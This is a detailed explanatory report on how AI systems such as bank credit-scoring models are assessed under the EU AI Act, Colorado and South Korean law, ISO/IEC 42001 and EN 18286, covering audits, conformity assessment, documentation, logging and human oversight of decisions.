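# How AI systems are assessed for reliability, human oversight and explainability under standards and regulation

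## What is assessed, by whom, and against which rules

A credit-scoring model is software that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to repay. A bank enters facts about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and the model returns a score. Some banks let the score decide routine applications, while at others a loan officer uses it to make the decision. Many of these models are AI systems, which roughly means that they derive the method for calculating a score from data, without a person writing each rule.

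Laws and technical standards increasingly require organisations that build and use AI systems to produce evidence about them, which someone then has to examine. An examiner of a bank's model, for example, will ask whether it works (reliability), whether people can oversee it (human oversight) and whether the bank can explain its decisions (explainability).

### Reliability, oversight and explainability

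Reliability means that a system consistently performs as intended under the conditions of use. The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets requirements for AI systems, defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines that purpose as the use that the supplier specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. So nobody can certify a score as reliable without specifying its use. A model built for credit-card customers on regular salaries may rank those customers well but rank self-employed mortgage applicants badly.

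To assess the reliability of a credit-scoring model, an assessor runs it on past applicants whose repayment record the bank already knows and compares the scores with the outcomes. The developers must have kept these applicants out of the training data. The AI Act divides most of reliability into accuracy, or how often the outputs are right, and robustness, or how well performance holds up when inputs, surroundings or components differ from what the developers expected. A recession would test the robustness of a model trained only on data from good years.

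Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop a system. In the bank this might be a loan officer who can overrule a score, an analyst who watches the refusal rate for sudden jumps, and a manager with the authority to switch the model off. The evidence includes both documents, such as job descriptions and training records, and behaviour, such as how often officers overrule the model and whether they are right when they do.

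Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for an output in a form the audience can use. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know which facts counted against the application, while the bank's model validators want the mathematics. One reason the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives for having rules is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the system has put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

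Article 3 of the original AI Act defines 68 terms, but not reliability, human oversight or explainability. An assessor has to work out what these terms mean from the Act's requirements and from standards.

Human oversight depends on explainability, because an overseer who cannot interpret an output cannot correct it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a state law on automated decisions, reflects this dependence in its definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision, must look at the relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it. Without that information, a loan officer with the authority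 to override a score would have no grounds for doing so.

The ban on defaulting to the output is meant to counter automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on machines. It is also by far the hardest item on the list to check. An assessor can read a training certificate, but if an officer agreed with the model 98 times out of 100, the agreement rate alone does not show whether the officer was deferring to the model or the model was good.

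An explanation does not show that the output is right. Suppose the bank correctly tells an applicant that the model lowered the score because of a loan default recorded in 2023. The default might belong to another person with the same name, or it might be real but the model might give old defaults far too much weight. The explanation helps the applicant catch the first error but not the second, which appears only when someone compares scores with repayments over thousands of loans. Similarly, the Colorado law lets consumers have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

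An explanation can be clear but wrong about the model. Specialists use "faithfulness" to mean how far an explanation reflects what produced the output. Human oversight can reduce reliability as well as improve it, since a loan officer who overrules correct scores makes the bank's lending worse.

### Law, guidance, standards and certificates

The rules an assessor checks the model against differ in how binding they are. The AI Act and the Colorado statute are binding law, so a public authority or a court can act against an organisation that breaks them.

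Guidance sets out how an authority interprets the law or intends to apply it. Examples include the European Commission's guidelines on which AI practices the Act prohibits and the supervisory guidance that financial supervisors issue to the banks they examine. Organisations follow guidance because the authority that wrote it will also be checking on them, but they can rely on it less than on a rule. In Colorado, for example, the state's Department of Law kept a start date of 1 January 2027 in its draft rules, and said in a cover letter that the attorney general would concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. The Chamber is a business lobby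 and was asking for a delay of at least twelve months, but its reading seems correct on this point, because the letter does not change businesses' duties.

Standards are technical documents written by standards bodies. Organisations adopt them voluntarily or because a customer insists. The best known in this area is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is an organisation's documented policies, roles and processes for controlling an activity. The EU gives legal effect to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. The provider can also prove compliance another way, but that is usually more work. So far the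 benefit is mostly theoretical. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act had been published by then, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

A certificate is an outside body's statement that it has checked something against a standard and found that it conforms. Its value depends on what the body checked. When a bank shows a customer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the customer learns that an auditor examined the bank's management system, but not how well its scoring model predicts default.

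### An organisation, a system or a single decision

That example depends on a distinction that causes a lot of confusion. Assessors use the term "AI assessment" for examining three different things, and evidence about one does not transfer to the others.

To assess the organisation, the assessor reads policies and interviews staff to find out whether the bank has a list of all its models, who can approve a new one, and who gets the complaint when one goes wrong. To assess a system, the assessor wants test results, documentation of the training data and the known limitations of a particular version. The version matters because test results from before a substantial modification no longer describe the system the bank is using. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters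 its intended purpose.

When an assessment covers a single decision, the file records the data used about one applicant, the score the model produced, what the loan officer did with that score, and what the bank told the applicant. A bank can be well run and still have a poor model, and even a good model will refuse some people who would have repaid.

The Colorado law imposes duties at more than one of these levels. A developer must describe the system's intended uses, training data and limitations to the businesses that use it. Those businesses must keep records for at least three years. After an adverse decision, they must also notify the person concerned and, on request, provide a human review.

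### Who carries out the assessment

The provider usually makes the first assessment. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Under the AI Act, a conformity assessment shows whether a system meets the legal requirements, and for many systems the provider performs it. The provider knows the system best but also has the strongest interest in seeing it pass, and much of the rest of the assessment structure exists because of that interest.

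A certification body is an independent organisation, typically a private company, that audits against a standard and issues certificates. The audited organisation chooses and pays it. A notified body may do similar work, and may be the same company, but its legal status differs because a state has designated it to carry out conformity assessments and a national notifying authority monitors it. Where the Act requires a notified body, the provider cannot rely on its own assessment instead.

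Supervisors are public authorities that mostly act after a system is in use. In the EU, market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems under the AI Act, and banks also answer to financial supervisors. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law's disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a business sixty days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed and the business did not commit it knowingly or repeatedly.

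Courts hear the fewest cases and hear them last. A judge decides a dispute between parties, often over a single decision, using whatever records remain from the earlier stages. The Colorado law gives refused applicants no new right to sue, but an applicant who alleges unlawful discrimination can still sue under the state's existing laws. The developer and deployer then bear fault in proportion to their share in the violation.

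### The AI Act's risk tiers

Which of these rules apply to an AI system in the EU depends on its risk tier, and the tier depends mainly on what the system is for. The first of the Act's four tiers consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, the generation of non-consensual intimate images. The second tier is high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the Act's technical requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product or a regulated product in its own right (the Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery), or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment software, exam scoring and credit scoring. The third tier, which includes chatbots, has only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth tier covers all other systems, which the Act treats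 as posing minimal or no risk. The Commission says that most AI systems pose limited to no risk. A bank could use the same statistical technique to score loan applicants and to forecast how much cash its machines will need over a weekend, and only the loan model would be high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for listed uses, such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027.

### Provider and deployer

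The Act divides its duties mainly between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives also have roles. If a bank buys a scoring model from a software company, the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider. A bank that builds its own model is both, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The split follows what each party can know, since the provider can test the model and document its limits, while the deployer knows who the applicants are and how loan officers use the scores. Some assessment therefore falls to the deployer alone. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the original Act, explains that an organisation must assess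 a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it to evaluate people's creditworthiness.

### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It places duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists duties to give a meaningful explanation of the outcome and the main criteria behind it, and to have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. Yoo (2026) reported just before the Act took effect that the government would hold back investigations and fines for at least a year, but the duties already apply.

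Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with the narrower Senate Bill 26-189, which covers decisions from 1 January 2027. If a business's automated system materially influenced an adverse decision, the business must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it within thirty days. It must also offer meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) described a lawsuit by the AI company xAI that might delay the law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

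In some of these laws, human oversight also helps determine whether a system falls under the strict rules. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's, apply only where a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, Zweifel-Keegan explains, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In South Korea, the degree of real human intervention is one of the factors in judging whether a system is high-impact. Businesses thus have a reason to overstate how much their staff do. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a Korean newspaper column on the high-impact category, the lawyer Lee (2026) doubts that a human name in the approval box will help a company whose staff simply copy the AI's ranking. In Lee's view, a process that consists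 only of an approve button leaves a record that the intervention was a formality.

A bank that builds its own scoring model has a different role under each law. In the EU it is both provider and deployer. In Colorado it is only a deployer, because the statute's definition of a developer excludes organisations that build a system for internal purposes and do not make it available to others. In South Korea it might argue that it is neither. The Korean act places its duties on businesses that *provide* AI, or provide products and services that use it, and Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out at a Seoul seminar in November 2026 that a bank could say it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. Kang did not endorse this reading and wants the law tightened to exclude it, according to Kim's (2026) news report on the seminar, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. If the reading held,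 the bank might not have to tell applicants that an AI system had screened them, and applicants who do not know this have little reason to ask for an explanation or a review.

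## What an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 shows

Whichever role these laws give the bank, it can have an outside auditor certify its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published the standard in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. India later adopted it unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adds only a national foreword.

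### The requirements, from scope to improvement

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the template ISO uses for all its management-system standards. A bank already certified for information security will recognise most of the headings.

Clause 4 requires the bank to decide which of its activities the management system covers. The bank could include only its fraud-detection department. The words "organization" and "top management" in the rest of the standard would then refer to that department and the people who run it, and the auditor would have no reason to look at lending. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore read its scope first. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy, provides resources and assigns responsibilities.

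Clause 6 requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment. In the risk assessment, the bank sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, estimates how likely each problem is and how much it would harm the bank, individuals or society, and decides which problems to deal with first. The impact assessment covers only how the AI system's deployment, intended use or foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. If the bank wrongly refuses a mortgage, for example, the impact assessment covers the family's possible loss of a house but not the bank's lost interest. The bank has to consider such effects on people and societies in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard from 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments but contains no requirements, so auditors do not certify against it.

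Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and record-keeping, and clause 8 covers putting the plans into practice. The bank must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. It must also control the relevant products and services it buys from suppliers.

Under clause 9, the bank decides what to monitor and measure, and how. It must run internal audits to check whether its procedures meet the standard and whether staff follow them. It can hire outsiders to do these audits. Top management then reviews the results. When something does not conform, clause 10 requires the bank to correct it, look for the cause, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere and review whether the correction worked.

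### Choosing the controls

Most of the standard's content about AI systems themselves is in Annex A, a list of 38 controls. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. For example, one control requires the organisation to record where its data came from, another requires it to keep event logs at least while the AI system is in use, and a third requires it to give outsiders a way to report harm.

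The organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls its risks call for, compares them with the annex to make sure it has not overlooked any, and adds any others it needs that the annex lacks. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reason for each inclusion or exclusion. It can exclude a control because its risk assessment did not show a need for it. Designated managers must approve the resulting plan and accept the remaining risks. Annex B has guidance on implementing each control, but the organisation does not have to justify departing from it.

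No control in Annex A is specifically about human oversight or explainability. The guidance in Annex B lists human oversight among the areas that may need someone in charge, and a bank that identifies careless approval of scores as a danger in its risk assessment would have to address it. But two certified banks can still differ greatly in how they handle oversight and explainability, and the only way to find out is to read their statements of applicability.

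### The certification audit

The general rules for the audit come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify all types of management systems. The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor mainly reviews documents, such as the scope, the policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the internal audit reports, and judges whether the bank is ready for the second stage. If it is, the auditor visits the bank to interview staff, watch them work and compare a sample of records with the procedures.

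The sample limits what the auditor can find. Suppose the bank has sixty models, six of which went into use without a test report, and the auditor picks five at random. The chance of missing all six is about 58%. Auditors improve their chances by choosing the riskier models, and the internal audits should have found some of the gaps already, but several models could still be untested even after a clean result.

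The auditor records each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. A major nonconformity, such as a bank never having held an internal audit, raises doubt about whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the bank must correct it before getting a certificate. The certification body can accept a plan for correcting a minor one, such as a single missing signature. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit that covers only part of the management system.

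ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, mainly on auditors' competence and the time they spend on the audit. Competence matters because many of these auditors come from information security. An auditor who knows only that field could read a model's test report without noticing that the developers had tested the model on the same applicants they had trained it on. ISO/IEC 42006 places no requirements on the bank, and it does not make the audit a test of the bank's models.

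### One control, from policy to record

Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document verification and validation measures for an AI system and to "specify criteria for their use". Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use.

Suppose the bank's AI policy forbids using untested models for lending. The risk assessment for the credit-scoring model identifies a danger that the model will rank self-employed applicants badly, so the bank includes A.6.2.4 in its statement of applicability and gives that danger as the reason. The model's specification, which a separate control requires, sets a minimum result for self-employed applicants as well as for employees. A test plan names the data, the method, the minimum results and the person who can approve the release. The bank tests version 3.2 of the model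 in March, the head of validation signs the report, and the model goes into use in April.

In September the auditor picks this model from the bank's list and asks for the report. The auditor checks that the test took place before the release, that the results met the bank's minimum and that the person who signed it had the authority to. The auditor also compares the version number in the report with the version now running. If the bank has since moved to version 3.3 and has no report for it, that is a nonconformity. The bank then has to test version 3.3, find out how it was released without a test, and check whether the same has happened with other models.

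A.6.2.4 requires the bank only to define its tests. The bank must also carry them out, because clause 8 requires it to implement the controls it has chosen, and the control on deployment requires it to make sure that an AI system meets the appropriate requirements before release. An auditor who read A.6.2.4 alone could accept a well-written test plan that nobody had ever used. The bank also chooses its test methods. ISO/IEC's draft specification *Artificial intelligence* describes several, including simulation and formal methods (the use of mathematics to prove how a system will behave).

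### What the certificate does not establish

The weak point in this chain is that the bank sets the minimum result itself. If it required the model to do only slightly better than chance, a model that did so would pass, and the records would be in order. A good auditor might ask how such a low minimum fits the bank's own risk assessment, and could record a nonconformity if it didn't. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no accuracy threshold that the auditor could apply, and it could hardly contain one, since it applies equally to credit scoring, machine translation and parcel sorting.

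The auditor does not run the model either. BSI, the British standards body and a large certification company, sells performance testing of AI models as a separate service. The July 2026 webinar *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) described that service as "complementary" to certification against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI has an interest in selling both, but the description is accurate because the certificate contains no test results.

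### EN 18286, the standard for the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 also has no special standing under the EU's AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with its requirements. The Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to write a new standard.

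The result is EN 18286:2026, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. BSI's slides, dated 21 July, list the standard as not yet published or cited.

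In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), "quality" means compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. In ordinary quality management, it means meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties. A scoring model that violated applicants' fundamental rights would be of poor quality under EN 18286, even if the bank using it were pleased with it.

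The new standard also takes away the provider's choice of controls. Adam Leon Smith, who described the draft in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a harmonised standard may not let the provider choose controls from a list, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Following a harmonised standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity, so if it could drop the control on testing and keep that presumption, it would in effect exempt itself from part of the law.

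The table compares the two standards, largely on the basis of the analysis by Naderi and colleagues.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI | How a provider keeps a defined set of AI systems in line with the AI Act |
| Controls | The organisation selects them and gives reasons | The provider cannot pick from a list |
| Testing | The organisation defines its own measures and criteria | Each AI system has to pass verification and validation gates during its life cycle |
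| Data | Controls that the organisation can exclude | Required procedures for managing data |
| After release | A control on monitoring, which the organisation can exclude | Post-market monitoring of each system |
| Incidents | A plan for informing users | Reports of serious incidents to the authorities |
| Effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

A validation gate is a point in development that an AI system cannot pass without a satisfactory result. An auditor working under EN 18286 could therefore expect a test record for the credit-scoring model and every other system in scope. In post-market monitoring, the provider keeps collecting evidence about the system once it is in use. For the scoring model, that would include checking whether approved applicants are repaying their loans.

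A bank certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has already done a good part of the work that EN 18286 requires. Naderi and colleagues find that the two standards overlap heavily on leadership, planning, staff competence and documentation, and least on controls for individual products. For providers without high-risk systems, they find that about 47% of the clauses in EN 18286 would work as written and another 37% after some reinterpretation, while the remaining 16% would lose their meaning. A bank could thus use much of EN 18286 for the model that forecasts how much cash its ATMs need, but it would get no legal benefit.

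Annex ZA of EN 18286 links the standard's clauses to Article 17, which lists what the quality management system of a high-risk system's provider must contain, including a strategy for complying with the Act, tests before, during and after development, data management, risk management, post-market monitoring, incident reporting and a division of responsibilities among managers and staff. The presumption of conformity covers these arrangements but not the Act's separate requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, for which CEN and CENELEC are preparing other standards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore went too far in announcing that the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 requires evidence about each system, but like ISO/IEC 42001 it does not specify how accurate the system has to be.

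It may also involve less outside scrutiny. For most high-risk systems, as Smith explains, the provider verifies that its own quality management system complies with Article 17, and a notified body does so mainly for biometric identification. A bank could therefore follow the stricter EN 18286 for its credit-scoring model without any outsider examining the result, unless it chose to pay for a certificate. Naderi and colleagues wrongly state on one slide that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment.

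### Whether process audits are worth having

An audit of processes could be a formality. The bank sets the scope and its own risk criteria, chooses its controls and decides what counts as a pass. It also selects and pays the auditor who checks that it has followed them. A bank that mainly wants the certificate can concentrate on producing tidy records.

No published study appears to compare the AI systems of certified and uncertified organisations, so the evidence has to come from other fields. The best of it concerns how auditors are paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically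 higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had a share of their readings measured again. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the plants reduced their emissions.

The parallel is not exact, because accreditation bodies supervise many certification bodies and an AI management system has no single number that an auditor could misreport. The lack of such a number could make matters worse, since nobody can later check with an instrument whether a bank's risk assessment was adequate.

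The argument for process audits is that models change, while a product test describes only one version. A bank may retrain its scoring model several times a year. It has to make sure that each new version is tested, that the result reaches someone who can stop the release, and that any later drop in performance is noticed. These are organisational tasks, and an auditor who asks for a dated report on the version now running gives the bank a good reason to have one. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) makes a similar claim, describing EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

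A process audit probably makes testing more regular, especially in an organisation with many models and high staff turnover, but it gives little reason to believe that the tests were demanding or the results good. The certificate alone does not describe the product, so a company considering buying a certified supplier's scoring model should also ask for the scope of the certificate, the statement of applicability and the latest validation report for the version on offer.

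## How a high-risk system is assessed under the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require a supplier that sells a credit-scoring model to banks in the EU to put the model through a conformity assessment before release, even if the supplier has a certified management system. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, has to classify the model, manage its risks, document it and build logging into it. Preparing this evidence is most of the work. For a credit-scoring model, the provider carries out the assessment itself by checking the evidence. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act in its current form, with the changes of July 2026 marked.

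### Classification

The provider first decides whether the model is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions or prepares material for an assessment. Software that sorts loan applications by branch would probably qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which rules out a credit-scoring model because predicting from someone's income and debts whether they will repay is profiling.

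A provider can claim the exemption without outside approval. It must write down its reasons before release, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to any authority that asks. An authority can overrule the provider later. The original Act would also have put a short summary of the reasons in the database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, dropped the summary to simplify registration. Journalists and campaign groups will be able to see which exemption a provider relies on, but not why. This makes it harder for them to spot providers that wrongly claim an exemption and so skip the rest of the procedure.

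### Risk management

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights when banks use the model as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could have foreseen. For example, a bank might use a score built for credit cards to decide on mortgages. The provider must first try to remove each risk through the model's design, then control the risks it cannot remove, and then give deployers the information and training to handle the rest. The provider updates the analysis when data from real use come in.

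Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act does not count harm to the organisation itself as a risk. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to its questions, that this difference is one reason why the standard does not satisfy Article 17.

The provider must also test the model before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. It could decide, for example, that the model may reject no more than 8% of the self-employed people in the test data who repaid their loans. Setting the figure first keeps the provider from loosening the threshold after seeing the results. But the provider chooses the figure itself, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, and also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

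### Technical documentation

The provider must compile the evidence in a file before release, keep the file up to date and hold it for ten years. Under Article 11, the file must show that the system meets the requirements and give authorities enough information to check this. Annex IV lists nine items that the file must contain.

| Item in Annex IV | What the file on a credit-scoring model might contain |
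|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, links to the bank's other software, instructions for use |
| 2. Development | Design choices, origin of the training data, test methods, signed and dated test reports |
| 3. Functioning and control | Known limits, including accuracy for particular groups of applicants |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why the chosen measures suit lending decisions |
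| 5. Risk management | The Article 9 analysis and the measures taken |
| 6. Changes | What the provider has altered since the first version |
| 7. Standards | The harmonised standards applied, or a description of what the provider did instead |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity |
| 9. Monitoring | The plan for following the model's performance in use |

The second item is by far the largest. The provider has to describe what it designed the model to optimise and which trade-offs it made. A model designed only to minimise the bank's losses will reject more good applicants than one also designed to limit wrong refusals. An assessor should be able to find the provider's choice between them in the file and ask about it.

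Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form of the technical documentation, and the July amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms. The documentation is not public. Authorities can demand it, and a notified body sees it if one takes part in the assessment, but a bank that buys the model is entitled only to the instructions for use.

### Automatic logging

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when the system has become a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The Act lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The provider of a credit-scoring model must decide which events to log. A useful log entry would probably include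 the time, the model version, the input data, the score and any override by a loan officer.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for credit scoring, because a borrower may default two years after the model produced the score, and a bank that had kept only the minimum could no longer trace how the model handled the application. Since the period must suit the purpose, an assessor should ask for a much longer one.

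Two future standards would add detail. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets common requirements for logging and an information model, and is meant for use alongside a risk management system (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). The other is prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes it as the counterpart of ISO/IEC 24970, with both serving Article 12.

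### Self-assessment or a notified body

The provider then carries out the conformity assessment. For a credit-scoring model, it follows the Annex VI procedure, which the Act calls internal control and which involves no outsider. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the model meets the requirements, and checks that the development process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. The same procedure applies to every use listed in Annex III except biometrics, so providers will assess their own recruitment software, exam-scoring systems and tools for pricing life insurance.

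Providers of biometric systems can choose either route only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can issue. Otherwise, they must use a notified body under Annex VII. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

An assessment under Annex VII goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The notified body approves the quality management system and audits it periodically. It also examines the technical documentation of the AI system itself, with full access to the training and testing data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it can require more or run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which is valid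 for up to four years for uses in Annex III. The notified body must also approve later changes that could affect compliance.

AI systems that are part of regulated products, such as surgical robots, go through the product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Notified bodies that already assess such products may also cover the AI requirements if authorities have checked their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028. The amendment also introduced codes for the types of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. "Agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks on their own) falls under a catch-all code for emerging technologies.

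Under the July amendment, if a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for that assessment and has a notified body carry it out.

The legislators limited third-party assessment because few certifiers had experience with AI outside product safety, and they described the limit as suitable for an initial phase. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to other uses in Annex III. Until it does, the main check on a careless self-assessment of a scoring model is the threat that a market surveillance authority may later request the file and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The effectiveness of this check will depend on how often authorities request files.

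### Declaration, CE marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which names the system, states that it complies with the Act and lists any harmonised standards applied. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for compliance. The provider then adds the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements and can be digital for software. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking. A bank that sees a CE marking without a number therefore knows that the provider assessed the model itself.

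The provider also registers the model in the EU database, with its purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. The public can look up most entries, but those for law enforcement and migration are in a restricted section. Refused applicants could look up the model and learn who made it if the bank had told them which system it used, but they would not find the test results there.

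### Monitoring and reassessment

Article 72 requires the provider of a scoring model to carry out post-market monitoring once banks are using the model. The provider depends on the banks for this, since only they know who repaid. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the monitoring plan. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The provider must normally report a serious incident, which can include a breach of fundamental-rights law, to the authorities within fifteen days of learning of it.

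A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes foreseen in the original assessment do not count as substantial, so providers can still retrain a model regularly. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring model could state in the technical documentation that the model will keep adjusting to new repayment data, using the same variables, and that each update must pass the original thresholds. Adding applicants' shopping history as a variable would require a new assessment.

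A bank that substantially modifies a model it bought becomes the provider and must do the assessment itself. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must give the bank sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, but this exception is of no use if the model was already high-risk.

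A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a model before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without any assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. The amendment clarified that this exemption depends on when the first copy was sold. This gives providers a reason to release early and then avoid changing the design, which is poor practice for a model that loses accuracy as the economy changes. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

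### How far the presumption of conformity reaches

A standard that spells out such general requirements would help a provider show that its model meets them. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after several stages. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. The draft goes out for public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through the national standards bodies. Those bodies then vote on the final text. The Commission reviews the adopted standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, which is when the presumption begins.

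The Commission reviews draft standards using a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible so that they can demonstrate compliance objectively. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft AI standards. They found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

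A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements that the standard addresses, and an authority can rebut this presumption with evidence that a particular system falls short. EN 18286, for example, creates no presumption about a model's accuracy. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman therefore overstates the effect of cited standards when it says that companies relying on them are "automatically deemed compliant". The main benefit for a provider is that an authority has to show what is wrong, whereas a provider that doesn't use a cited standard has to show from the beginning why its own solution is good enough.

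If a high-risk system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets that law's essential requirements, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration under that law covers them.

A requirement still applies when no harmonised standard covers it. The provider describes its own solution under item 7 of the technical documentation and can draw on international standards, published drafts or research. The Commission can write common specifications where standards are missing, and these also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026, however, it had no plans to write any and was considering guidance instead.

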